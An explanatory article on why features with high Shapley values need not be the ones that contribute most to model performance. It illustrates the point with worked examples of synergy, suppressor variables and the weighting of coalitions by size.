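# Why features with high Shapley values need not contribute most to model performance

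## How model performance is divided into Shapley values

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a group's payoff among its members. Each member receives the average of what they add when they join the others. Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in the early 1950s, and economists have long used it to split profits and costs. Machine-learning researchers apply it to predictive models, treating a model's features as the members and its performance as the payoff. Features are the model's input variables, such as a patient's age or blood sugar level in a model that predicts diabetes.

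Each feature's share is a number, so features can be ranked by it. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, warned against assuming that the top-ranked features contribute most to performance. They argued that even when the shares are calculated correctly, a fair division of the full model's performance may be a poor guide to which features a good smaller model needs.

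### Features as players

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) describes the set-up as a "feature selection game". The players are the n features, and a coalition is any subset S of them. For each coalition, an analyst trains a model on only the features in S and scores its predictions on test data. The payoff function v(S) is the model's performance, measured from a baseline so that the empty set scores zero.

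The baseline matters because a model with no features still gets some cases right. A classifier without features can always guess the most common class, and Cohen, Dror and Ruppin (2005), in *Feature Selection Based on the Shapley Value*, assigned the accuracy of that guess to the empty set. Tripathi, Hemachandra and Trivedi (2020), in *Interpretable feature subset selection*, subtracted the baseline instead, defining v(S) as the training error of a classifier without features minus that of a classifier with the features in S. Subtracting the same constant from every payoff doesn't change the Shapley values, because they depend only on differences between payoffs.

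The marginal contribution of feature i to a coalition S is the change in payoff when i joins S, or v(S with i) − v(S). Two marginal contributions have their own names. A feature's standalone payoff, v(i), is the payoff from that feature alone. Its removal loss, or leave-one-out contribution, is the payoff lost when the analyst removes it from the full set.

A model with two features might have v(1) = 6, v(2) = 0 and v(1,2) = 10, measured in percentage points of accuracy above the baseline. Feature 2 is useless alone but adds 4 points when combined with feature 1. Crediting each feature with its standalone payoff assigns only 6 of the 10 points, while crediting each with the loss from removing it assigns 10 + 4 = 14. Shapley's solution is to add the features one at a time, credit each with what it adds, and average that credit over all possible orders.

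| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 2, then 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8 | 2 |

The shares of 8 and 2 add up to 10.

### The formula

For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is a sum over every coalition S that does not contain i:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and n! is the number of ways to put n features in order. The second bracket is the marginal contribution, and the first is its weight. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, arranged the players in a random order and defined a player's value as their expected marginal worth to the players who come before them. The weight is the probability that those predecessors are exactly the members of S. Shida, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective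 Inference for Shapley-Based Feature Selection in Nonlinear Regression Models*, give the count. There are |S|! ways to order the features ahead of i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to order those behind it, out of n! orders. Every coalition size therefore carries the same total weight.

Three features can be added in six orders. In an example from Rozemberczki and colleagues, features 1, 2 and 3 score 7, 11 and 14 alone. The pairs score v(1,2) = 18, v(1,3) = 21 and v(2,3) = 23, and all three features together score 25.

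| | Adds when first (two orders) | Adds when second (one order each) | Adds when last (two orders) | Average over the six orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 7 | 7 after feature 2, 7 after feature 3 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Feature 2 | 11 | 11 after feature 1, 9 after feature 3 | 4 | 8.3 |
| Feature 3 | 14 | 14 after feature 1, 12 after feature 2 | 7 | 11.3 |

For example, if the features are added in the order 2, 3, 1, feature 2 gives a payoff of 11, feature 3 raises it to 23, and feature 1 raises it to 25.

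Each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions, so 20 features form 1,048,576 coalitions, each of which may require a newly trained model. Analysts therefore usually sample at random the orders in which features are added, and average each feature's contribution over the sample.

Each term in the sum, v(S with i) − v(S), is the performance that a model using S and i would lose if i were removed. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of these leave-one-out scores over all submodels, only one of which is the full model. Shapley drew much the same contrast in 1967, using the example of a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who supply the labour. Under pure competition, a peasant's wage equals the marginal productivity of labour at full production, which is roughly how much the harvest would shrink if one peasant left. Shapley observed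 that this wage can be higher or lower than the peasant's Shapley value, depending on the shape of the production curve.

### What the axioms guarantee

Much of the Shapley value's standing rests on four properties, usually presented as axioms. For features they come to this:

- Efficiency: the Shapley values of all the features add up to the payoff of the full set.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition has a Shapley value of zero.
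- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them have equal Shapley values.
- Additivity: if one payoff function is the sum of two others, each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its values under those two.

A feature is a null player only if it adds nothing to any combination of features. In the two-feature case, feature 2 has a standalone payoff of zero but is not a null player, because it adds 4 when feature 1 is present. Additivity matters when an analyst combines measures. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a payoff that adds a classifier's accuracy to another score of its quality. A feature's share of that total is its share of the accuracy plus its share of the other score.

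Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all four conditions, so anyone who accepts them has only one way to split the full model's payoff among its features. His own list had three axioms, according to *Shapley value* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, with a version of efficiency that also covered null players.

The efficiency axiom requires the shares to add up to the payoff of the full feature set, and the other three axioms govern how the shares relate to marginal contributions. None of them concerns which two features, or which ten, perform best together. Fryer and colleagues conclude that the axioms give no general guarantee that the Shapley value suits feature selection, and that in some cases they may imply the opposite.

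### Three meanings of "strongest contributor"

"The feature that contributes most" can mean at least three things: the feature with the highest payoff when used alone, the feature whose removal lowers the full model's performance most, or a member of the best-performing set of k features, for some k.

In an invented example with three features, the feature with the highest standalone payoff has the lowest Shapley value. Features 1, 2 and 3 have standalone payoffs of 6, 5 and 4. The pairs have payoffs v(1,2) = 7, v(1,3) = 6 and v(2,3) = 11, and the full set has a payoff of 12.

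| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone payoff | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Removal loss | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Member of the best pair | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley value | 3 | 5 | 4 |

A hospital that can afford only one test should buy feature 1. If it can afford two, it should buy features 2 and 3, even though feature 1 alone performs better than either of them alone. If it already runs all three tests, losing feature 2 would reduce model performance most. The Shapley ranking (2, then 3, then 1) correctly identifies the best pair and the most damaging loss, but it puts the best single test last.

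The best subset of size 1 is the feature with the largest standalone payoff, and the best subset of size n − 1 leaves out the feature with the smallest removal loss. For sizes in between, neither the standalone payoffs nor the removal losses determine which subset is best.

Writers on feature selection do not all mean the same thing by "contribute most". Fryer and colleagues use the third sense, since they want a subset that scores well at low cost. In *MinShap*, Zheng and Raskutti (2026) ask about removal loss, or whether a feature still adds anything once all the others are present. They treat selection as a different scientific question from attribution, which measures how much a feature contributes, and they consider averaging suited only to attribution.

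### When all the answers agree

In one simple situation the choice of meaning makes no difference. Suppose each feature i brings a fixed amount w(i) wherever it goes, so that the payoff of a coalition is the sum of its members' amounts. Such a payoff is additive. (The additivity axiom is another matter: it concerns the sum of two payoff functions, and the Shapley value satisfies it whether or not the payoff is additive.)

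Under an additive payoff, adding feature i to any coalition S that lacks it changes the payoff by the same amount, w(i). The feature's standalone payoff and removal loss therefore both equal w(i), and so does its Shapley value, which is an average of these changes. The best subset of size k consists of the k features with the largest w(i), which are also the k features with the largest Shapley values. If v(2) in the two-feature case were 4 instead of 0, the payoff would be additive and the Shapley values would be 6 and 4, the same as the standalone payoffs and the removal losses.

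Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the same observation in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, with training examples as the players instead of features. When the payoff is additive, the Shapley values in any subset sum to that subset's payoff, so an analyst could rebuild the whole payoff function from the n Shapley values alone. This is generally impossible for other payoffs, because n numbers cannot encode 2ⁿ separate payoffs.

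If the Shapley ranking disagrees with one of the three meanings of "contributes most", the payoff is not additive, but a non-additive payoff does not always cause a disagreement. In the example from Rozemberczki and colleagues, the standalone payoffs sum to 32 and the full set scores only 25, so the payoff is not additive. The Shapley ranking is 3, 2, 1, which is consistent with all three meanings. Feature 3 has the highest payoff alone, causes the largest loss when removed (7, against 4 and 2 for the others), and belongs to the best pair, with feature 2. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) contains a theorem that covers this case. If the payoff is an increasing function of some additive score, the k features with the highest Shapley values form the best subset of size k, for every k. The example meets this condition because scores of 3, 4 and 5 for features 1, 2 and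 3 have sums that rank all the subsets in the same order as their payoffs.

### Selecting the top k

Fryer and colleagues describe top-k selection in three steps: choose a payoff function, compute the Shapley value of every feature, and keep the k features with the highest values. A common variant keeps every feature whose value exceeds a threshold.

Cohen and colleagues made an early proposal of this kind in 2005, but their procedure was more cautious than the one that later became common. Their algorithm estimates contributions from coalitions of limited size, selects or eliminates a few features, and then repeats the estimates for those that remain. They had reason to repeat them because, in one of their experiments, selecting a single feature considerably raised the contribution of another. The version that starts with all the features and eliminates some in each round gave the best or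 equal best accuracy on five of seven datasets and came second on the other two. They justified using the Shapley value by its axioms, and they valued it for taking interactions between features into account, which a method that scores each feature alone cannot do.

Tripathi and colleagues compute the Shapley values once rather than repeatedly, then keep either a user-chosen number of top-ranked features or those that pass a fixed cut-off. The cut-off comes from dividing the training error among the features. Each feature is assigned an equal share of the baseline error minus its Shapley value, and it counts as important if the result is negative. They favored this division because, in their view, it gives each feature exactly its fair share.

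Some researchers rank features by SHAP, which applies the Shapley formula to single predictions instead of to performance. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2020), in *From explanations to feature selection*, reported better results with SHAP than with three common selection algorithms. *φ-Table* (2025) uses a SHAP ranking to choose the k features for a statistical summary of a model. Shida and colleagues instead select the top k features by Shapley-weighted reductions in regression loss, then test whether the chosen features' effects could be noise.

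In the three-step version, the analyst never looks up the payoff of the k features she keeps. If she has computed the Shapley values exactly, she already has that payoff and the payoff of every other set of k features, so she could pick the best set directly.

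## Synergy: features that are worth nothing alone

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match. Suppose a classifier has to predict it, and each bit is set by a separate fair coin flip. A classifier given only one bit is right half the time, because the other bit is equally likely to match it or differ, while a classifier given both is always right. Measured as accuracy above the 0.5 baseline, each bit alone is worth 0 and the pair is worth 0.5. Whichever bit is added second contributes the whole 0.5, and each bit is second in one of the two possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.25.

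An analyst who keeps only one of the bits because its Shapley value is 0.25 gets no improvement in performance. The improvement of 0.5 requires both bits, and each bit's Shapley value is half of it. Features like these have synergy, meaning that together they improve performance by more than the sum of their separate improvements.

### Splitting a group's amount equally

In 1963 the economist John Harsanyi separated what a group of players produces jointly from what its smaller subgroups already produce. The joint part is the group's dividend. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) gives the calculation as a recursion, which starts from single features and works upwards:

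Δ(S) = v(S) − Σ Δ(T), summed over every smaller group T inside S

A single feature's dividend is its standalone payoff. A pair's dividend is v(i,j) − v(i) − v(j), which is positive if the two features are synergistic and negative if they overlap. For exclusive-or, the dividends are 0 for each feature and 0.5 for the pair. The earlier model with payoffs of 6, 0 and 10 has dividends of 6 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and 4 for the pair.

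It follows from the recursion that a coalition's payoff is the sum of the dividends of all the groups inside it. Any payoff function can therefore be written as a list of amounts, one for each group, that are added to a coalition's payoff when it contains every member of that group.

The axioms determine how to share each amount. Consider a payoff function that equals some amount a whenever every member of a group S is present, and 0 otherwise. With a set to 1, this is what game theorists call a unanimity game, and *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) builds its account of dividends on such games. A feature outside S never adds anything, so the null player axiom gives it zero. The members of S play identical roles, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency makes those shares add up to a, so each member receives a divided by the size of S. Since the original payoff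 function is a sum of functions like this one, additivity allows the analyst to add up a feature's shares:

φ(i) = Σ Δ(S) / |S|, summed over every group S that contains i

In the earlier model, feature 1 gets 6 plus half of 4, which is 8, and feature 2 gets the other half, which is 2. Averaging over orders of arrival gave the same values.

Fryer and colleagues connect the equal split with the balanced contributions property, which can replace every axiom except efficiency. It requires that removing feature j lower feature i's value by as much as removing i lowers j's. Removing either exclusive-or bit lowers the other's value from 0.25 to 0.

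Dividends can be negative too. In the example from Rozemberczki and colleagues, features 2 and 3 score 11 and 14 alone but only 23 together, so their pair has a dividend of −2. The three features together have a dividend of −5. Feature 3's Shapley value is therefore 14 minus half of 2 minus a third of 5, which is 11.3, as before.

### A top pair that is worth nothing

Synergy can spoil a selection even with only five features. Suppose that A, B and C are worth 12 when all three are present, and nothing in any smaller combination. D and E are worth 3 each, whatever else is in the model. The only nonzero dividends are 12 for the group A, B, C and 3 each for D and E. The Shapley values are therefore 4 each for A, B and C, and 3 each for D and E.

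| Features to keep | Highest Shapley values | Payoff | Best choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B or C | 0 | D or E | 3 |
| 2 | two of A, B and C | 0 | D and E | 6 |
| 3 | A, B and C | 12 | A, B and C | 12 |
| 4 | A, B, C and one other | 15 | A, B, C and one other | 15 |

Top-k selection works when k is three or four but fails completely when k is one or two. An analyst who keeps the top two features discards the only two that are useful on their own.

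Real data can have this structure. Let each feature be −1 or +1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and let the outcome be √12 × A × B × C + √3 × D + √3 × E. If the payoff is the variance that the best possible prediction explains, D and E contribute 3 each. The product term accounts for a variance of 12, but a model that lacks any one of A, B and C can't predict their product at all, because it is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever the values of the other two.

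No feature in the example is redundant, and none ever lowers the payoff. Every dividend is zero or positive, which makes this a "positive" game in the terminology of *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value*. In a positive game, the Shapley values in any subset add up to at least the subset's payoff, and often to more. For a selected subset K, the excess is calculated by taking each group that lies partly inside K and partly outside, multiplying its dividend by the fraction of its members in K, and adding up the results. If K consists of A and B, their Shapley values add up to 8, which is two thirds of the group's 12 points, but the payoff is 0 because A and B can't produce any of those points on their own.

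Choosing features by Shapley value can lose more payoff when the group of synergistic features is larger. If ten features are worth 100 together but nothing when any is missing, each has a Shapley value of 10. Nine other features that each add 9, whichever other features are included, rank below them. Choosing the top nine features then gives a payoff of 0, while choosing the nine lower-ranked ones gives 81.

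Splitting each dividend unequally would not correct the ranking in the five-feature example. *Beyond Shapley Values* describes a family of such rules, the Harsanyi set, in which the members of a group can receive any non-negative shares that add up to its dividend. Whatever shares the analyst chooses, at least one of A, B and C receives 4 or more and outranks both D and E, so the best pair never takes the top two places. This is partly because the efficiency axiom requires the shares to account for all 12 points. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that this requirement may be undesirable when features interact or are correlated.

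Giving up the efficiency axiom wouldn't solve the whole problem, though. The best pair of features is D and E, but the best three are A, B and C. No single ranking can identify both sets, because its top three must include its top two.

### When a worthless player deserves first place

A feature that is useless alone can deserve a high rank. In the glove game, a standard example from game theory, one player has a left glove and two players have a right glove each. A matching pair sells for 1, and unmatched gloves are worth nothing. The left glove adds 1 unless it arrives first, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A right glove adds 1 only when it arrives second, after the left glove, which happens in one of the six orders, so each right glove has a value of 1/6.

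All three gloves have a standalone payoff of 0. The left glove still rightly ranks first, because every pair that sells includes it. Removing it from the full set lowers the payoff by 1, while removing either right glove leaves the payoff unchanged. Fryer and colleagues' secret holder is also worthless alone and also belongs to every best pair, but it ranks last. A score based on each player's smallest marginal contribution, the idea behind Zheng and Raskutti's MinShap, would give all three gloves zero.

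Features can produce the same game. Suppose the target is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, and the dataset contains the first bit once and the second bit in two identical columns. Accuracy rises by 0.5 only when a model has the first bit and at least one copy of the second. The first bit has a Shapley value of 1/3, and each copy of the second has 1/12. Top-2 selection keeps the first bit and one copy of the second, which is one of the two best pairs.

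The left glove's 2/3 and feature A's 4 both depend on partners, so it is a mistake to read either as what the glove or feature contributes alone. The mistake is harmless with the gloves, because the left glove needs only one partner and the next player in the ranking is always a suitable one. Feature A needs both B and C, but an analyst who keeps only two features must drop one of the three.

### Suppressor variables

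Synergy also occurs in ordinary linear regression, without products or exclusive-ors, when one predictor measures the noise in another. Let the outcome Y be a signal s with variance 1, and let n be independent noise with variance 9. The predictors are X1 = s + n and X2 = n. The payoff is R², the proportion of the outcome's variance that the regression explains.

Only a tenth of the variance of X1 is signal, so its R² is 0.1. X2 is noise uncorrelated with the outcome, so its R² is 0. Subtracting X2 from X1 leaves s, so the two together have an R² of 1. The dividends are 0.1 for X1, 0 for X2 and 0.9 for the pair, which gives X1 a Shapley value of 0.55 and X2 a value of 0.45.

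Suppose the outcome also includes an independent part t with variance 0.4, and a third predictor, X3, measures t exactly. The payoff is now explained variance instead of a proportion, which leaves the Shapley values of X1 and X2 at 0.55 and 0.45. X3 adds 0.4 to the variance explained by any combination of the other predictors, so its Shapley value is 0.4, the lowest of the three. But an analyst with room for only one predictor should take X3, since X1 alone explains only 0.1 and X2 alone explains nothing.

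Statisticians call X2 a suppressor variable. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can still improve a prediction through its correlation with other predictors, and named it a suppressor because it suppresses irrelevant variance in them. *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) traces the idea back to a 1939 paper by Mendershausen on "clearing variates".

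Pandey and Elliott also collect cases from real data. In a 2003 study of administrators' salaries at private educational institutions, Walker found a correlation of only 0.014 between salary and level of education. Adding education to the regression nevertheless raised R² from 0.22 to 0.36. If the other predictors count as one player, education has a Shapley value of about 0.07 despite explaining almost nothing alone. At public institutions the gain was much smaller, from 0.26 to 0.28. Pandey and Elliott warn researchers against the common practice of discarding variables before a regression merely because they correlate weakly with the outcome. Ranking variables by standalone payoff would also undervalue those that are useful only in combination.

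*Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression* (Shieh, 2006) compares two competing definitions of suppression. Under Conger's (1974), suppression occurs when a predictor's standardized regression coefficient is larger in absolute value than its simple correlation with the outcome. Velicer's (1978) requires the full model's R² to exceed the R² of one predictor alone plus the R² of all the others together. With two predictors, Velicer's condition holds exactly when the pair has a positive dividend. Shieh also points out that suppression in Velicer's sense is always mutual, which is consistent with the dividend belonging to the pair rather than to either predictor.

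*Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) gives correlations for several two-predictor cases, from which the dividends can be calculated. In each case below, X1 correlates at 0.44 with the outcome and at 0.60 with X2.

| Case | Correlation of X2 with outcome | Separate R² values, summed | R² together | Dividend of the pair | Shapley value of X2 |
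|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal suppression | −0.20 | 0.234 | 0.530 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Classical suppression | 0 | 0.194 | 0.303 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Negative suppression | 0.10 | 0.204 | 0.236 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Redundancy | 0.33 | 0.303 | 0.200 | −0.10 | 0.06 |

X2 has nearly the same Shapley value in the classical and redundant cases, although its correlation with the outcome is zero in the first and 0.33 in the second. The value is half of a joint gain in the classical case, and a standalone payoff of 0.11 minus a deduction for overlap in the redundant case. The Shapley value alone does not show which case applies.

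Regression coefficients are also an unreliable guide to synergy. If X2 had a correlation of 0.20 with the outcome, its coefficient would be −0.10, opposite in sign to the correlation. Adding X2 would raise the coefficient of X1 from 0.44 to 0.50, so Conger's condition would hold. But the pair's R² would be 0.200, less than the 0.234 sum of the two features' separate R² values, so the pair's dividend would be negative.

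Methods that add or drop predictors one at a time can also miss suppression. Shieh shows that the test they use at each step, which checks whether a predictor significantly improves the current model, doesn't fully match either definition. Forward selection has a particular weakness because it starts with the predictors that do best alone. With exclusive-or, it would add neither bit, although both have positive Shapley values.

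### Should a suppressor receive credit?

Several researchers in explainable AI, which develops methods for interpreting models, consider it a fault when a method gives credit to suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical dependency with the outcome. Its linear test data contain known suppressors, so researchers can check whether a method highlights the right features. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) report in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that most methods in the 2021 study highlighted suppressors.

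Wilming and colleagues then used algebra instead of experiments to study a two-feature classification problem. Feature 1 contains the signal plus noise, and feature 2, the suppressor, contains only noise correlated with the noise in feature 1. They derived the exact score that each method gives feature 2. The score was non-zero for permutation importance, which measures how much performance drops when a feature's values are shuffled, for SHAP, and for LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to nearby cases.

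The suppressor's Shapley share of R² depends on whether the analyst retrains the model for each subset of features. With retraining, the share is non-zero. It is negative in Wilming and colleagues' formula, because they rescale the model's weights, but positive with an ordinary R², as in the example above. If the analyst instead reuses the full model's weights for every subset, the share is exactly zero. Wilming and colleagues consider this version appropriate for their problem.

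The suppressor gets zero credit because the method assumes that X1 predicts just as well without it. In the example with s and n, the full model is X1 − X2. Reusing its weights splits the R² of 1 into each predictor's weight times its covariance with the outcome, which is 1 for X1 and 0 for X2. A subset's payoff is the sum of its members' terms, so the Shapley values are also 1 and 0. But this gives X1 alone a payoff of 1, although a regression on X1 alone explains only 0.1 of the variance.

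*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) explains why credit for suppressors can mislead. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A model can use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high importance score for age may conclude that the disease is more common at certain ages, or that the model is faulty, but neither conclusion follows. In the paper's simplest example, where subtracting a suppressor recovers the outcome perfectly, the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor even though the model uses it.

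In an example from *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Diabetes raises the reading by 40, while breakfast carbohydrates and other noise each add variation with a standard deviation of 10. The combined noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so diabetes shifts the reading by 2.8 standard deviations. Correcting for breakfast increases the shift to 4. Shapley values of the predictions show a negative relation between carbohydrates and diabetes, because a large breakfast can explain a high reading without diabetes. Someone could easily misread this as evidence that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

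The proposed remedy changes how the other features enter the calculation. Ordinary Shapley values compare predictions at observed glucose levels. The new version measures how much carbohydrates would reveal about diabetes if someone set the glucose level artificially, which would break its connection to both breakfast and disease. Carbohydrates would then reveal nothing, so they receive zero, and the benefit of knowing about breakfast counts towards glucose instead. The method requires a correct causal diagram, which analysts often lack.

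Martin and Haufe do not recommend scoring each feature alone, because that would miss real interactions. Their example is the product of two independent binary features. The published version codes the features as 0 and 1, which means each feature does help to predict the product by itself. The argument holds if the features are coded as −1 and +1 instead.

Whether breakfast should score zero depends on what the score is for. Someone investigating the causes of diabetes has good reason to want a zero, but a clinic deciding which information to collect does not, because it would lose the correction if it stopped recording breakfast. In the regression example, removing X2 lowers R² from 1 to 0.1. Its Shapley value of 0.45 fairly reflects the pair's reliance on it, provided the clinic also keeps X1.

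### Equal shares of a product

The equal split is open to a different objection when the payoff is a single prediction instead of performance. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a model that multiplies d independent features, each with a mean of zero. The payoff of a subset is the expected prediction when only the values in that subset are known.

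If any feature is unknown, the expected product is zero because it includes that feature's mean, which is zero, as a factor. The payoff is therefore zero for every subset except the full set, whose payoff is the prediction. Only the full set can have a nonzero dividend, so each feature receives 1/d of the prediction regardless of its value. With two features equal to 10 and 0.1, the prediction is 1 and each gets 0.5.

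Equal shares are somewhat reasonable, because replacing either feature with its mean of zero reduces the prediction to zero. The sizes of the features' values also depend on the units, since an analyst could divide one feature by 100 and multiply the other by 100 without changing the prediction. But equal shares don't help a reader decide which input to change. Raising the first feature by one unit, from 10 to 11, increases the prediction from 1 to 1.1, while raising the second by one unit, from 0.1 to 1.1, increases it from 1 to 11.

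Kumar and colleagues trace the difficulty to the additivity axiom, which they consider less natural for models that are not themselves additive. Without additivity, other rules are possible, such as giving null players zero and dividing the payoff equally among the other players. In the five-feature example, this rule would give every feature 3.6, so A, B and C would no longer differ from D and E. Additivity preserves the difference because it requires each group's amount to be divided separately. The product model has only one amount to divide, so the equal-division rule and the Shapley value give the same answer.

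## How the formula weights coalitions of different sizes

A feature's Shapley value averages what the feature adds to models of every size, from a model with no other features to one with all the others. An analyst would seriously consider only a few of those models. In the five-feature example, A, B and C outrank D and E because of what they add to models that already have at least two features, which doesn't help an analyst who can keep only two. Whether the ranking is useful therefore depends partly on how much weight each model size gets in the average.

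### The weight of one coalition and of one size

Suppose a coalition has s features, none of which is feature i. The formula multiplies i's marginal contribution to it by s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!. The number of such coalitions is C(n−1, s), the number of ways to choose s features from the other n − 1, which equals (n − 1)! / (s! × (n − s − 1)!). Substituting this into the weight gives a simpler expression, the one that Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, use:

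weight of one coalition of size s = 1 / (n × C(n−1, s))

Multiplying by the number of coalitions of that size gives their total weight, which is 1/n for every s.

The random order of arrival gives the same result, because feature i is equally likely to land in any of the n places. The number of features ahead of it is therefore equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1.

A feature's contribution at size s is its marginal contribution averaged over all coalitions of s other features. The Shapley value is the plain average of these n contributions. In the earlier example with standalone payoffs of 6, 5 and 4, they are:

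| | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Feature 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Feature 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

For example, feature 2 adds 1 when it joins feature 1 and 7 when it joins feature 3, so its average contribution at size 1 is 4. A feature's contribution at size 0 is always its standalone payoff, and its contribution at the largest size is always the loss from removing it from the full set.

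With ten features, the weights differ greatly between coalitions. The table compares them with the weights of the Banzhaf value, a rule best known from the study of voting power that weights every coalition equally.

| Other features in the coalition | Coalitions of each size | Shapley weight of one coalition | Shapley weight of each size | Banzhaf weight of one coalition | Banzhaf weight of each size |
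|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 9 | 1 | 1/10 | 10% | 1/512 | 0.2% |
| 1 or 8 | 9 | 1/90 | 10% | 1/512 | 1.8% |
| 2 or 7 | 36 | 1/360 | 10% | 1/512 | 7.0% |
| 3 or 6 | 84 | 1/840 | 10% | 1/512 | 16.4% |
| 4 or 5 | 126 | 1/1260 | 10% | 1/512 | 24.6% |

In a model with ten features, a feature's standalone payoff has a weight of 1/10 in its Shapley value, 126 times the weight of its contribution to any one coalition of four other features. The Banzhaf value weights the two equally, but there are so many coalitions of four that together they have about a quarter of the total weight.

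### What "favours extreme team sizes" means

Fryer and colleagues observe that the Shapley value gives a player's contribution to a single coalition more weight when that coalition is very small or very large than when it is medium-sized. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) similarly describes the Shapley value as emphasizing very small and very large coalitions, and the Banzhaf value as treating all coalitions equally.

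Both descriptions are right about single coalitions, but every size has the same total weight, so extreme sizes don't count for more overall. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) notes that the Shapley value spreads its weight evenly over sizes, whereas the Banzhaf value spreads it evenly over coalitions. The Shapley value therefore gives extreme sizes more total weight than the Banzhaf value does, and the ratio between the two grows as features are added. With 20 features, the standalone payoff gets 5% of the Shapley weight and about 0.0002% of the Banzhaf weight.

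The Shapley value also gives a coalition of s features the same weight as one of n − 1 − s features, so a feature's standalone payoff counts as much as the loss from removing it from the full set.

An error in Fryer and colleagues' explanation obscures this symmetry. They describe a player's contribution to teams of size k as an average over all C(d, k) teams of that size, where d is the number of players. But a player can only join teams it does not already belong to, and there are C(d−1, k) of those. With ten players and k = 9, their count gives ten teams, although only one team of nine lacks the player. Using their count would give the removal loss a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/10, and would wrongly suggest that the Shapley value gives small teams more weight than large ones. Their formula and worked examples are correct.

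KernelSHAP, a popular method for estimating Shapley values, may also cause confusion because its weights favour very small and very large coalitions, even when added up over all coalitions of the same size. Olsen and Jullum (2024) explain in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* that the method fits a regression, which gives each feature a score so that the scores in each coalition add up as nearly as possible to the coalition's payoff. A coalition of s features has a weight of (n − 1) / (C(n, s) × s × (n − s)). With ten features, all the coalitions of size 1 together have a weight of 1, and all those of size 5 have a weight of 0.36. However, these weights apply to errors in matching payoffs, not to marginal contributions. When the fit includes every coalition, its solution is the ordinary Shapley value, in which the marginal contributions to coalitions of each size have a total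 weight of 1/n.

### How small models shape the score

Analysts with dozens of features available seldom choose a model that uses only one or two. These small models can still determine much of a feature's Shapley value, because the first few features often improve performance far more than later ones do.

Suppose any s of 100 interchangeable features have a payoff of 100 × s/(s + 1) points, so one feature has a payoff of 50, two have 66.7 and three have 75. All 100 have a payoff of 99, so each feature has a Shapley value of 0.99. The formula puts only 2% of its weight on coalitions of sizes 0 and 1. But a feature adds 50 points at size 0 and 16.7 at size 1, out of 99 across the 100 sizes, so about 67% of its Shapley value comes from models with one or two features.

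Suppose one of the 100 features is replaced with one that adds nothing to a model with fewer than two other features, but adds twice as much as an ordinary feature to any larger model. The best model of any size from three features up includes it, yet its Shapley value is only 0.65, while the others stay at about 0.99. Its value is low because it adds nothing to the smallest models, where other features bring large gains, even though nobody intends to use models that small.

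Fryer and colleagues raise the same concern about single-feature models. A feature's poor performance in such a model can weigh heavily in its Shapley value, even if the model is unattractive. Their secret holder loses its place in the ranking this way because it is worthless alone.

Models that exceed the analyst's limit on features can also distort the ranking. In the five-feature example, A, B and C are worth 12 if all three are present and nothing otherwise, while D and E are worth 3 each.

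| | Size 0 | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| D or E | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

An analyst who can keep only two features will never add one to a model that already has two. Coalitions of size 2, 3 and 4 are therefore irrelevant to her, but the formula gives them three fifths of the weight, and all of A's score comes from them.

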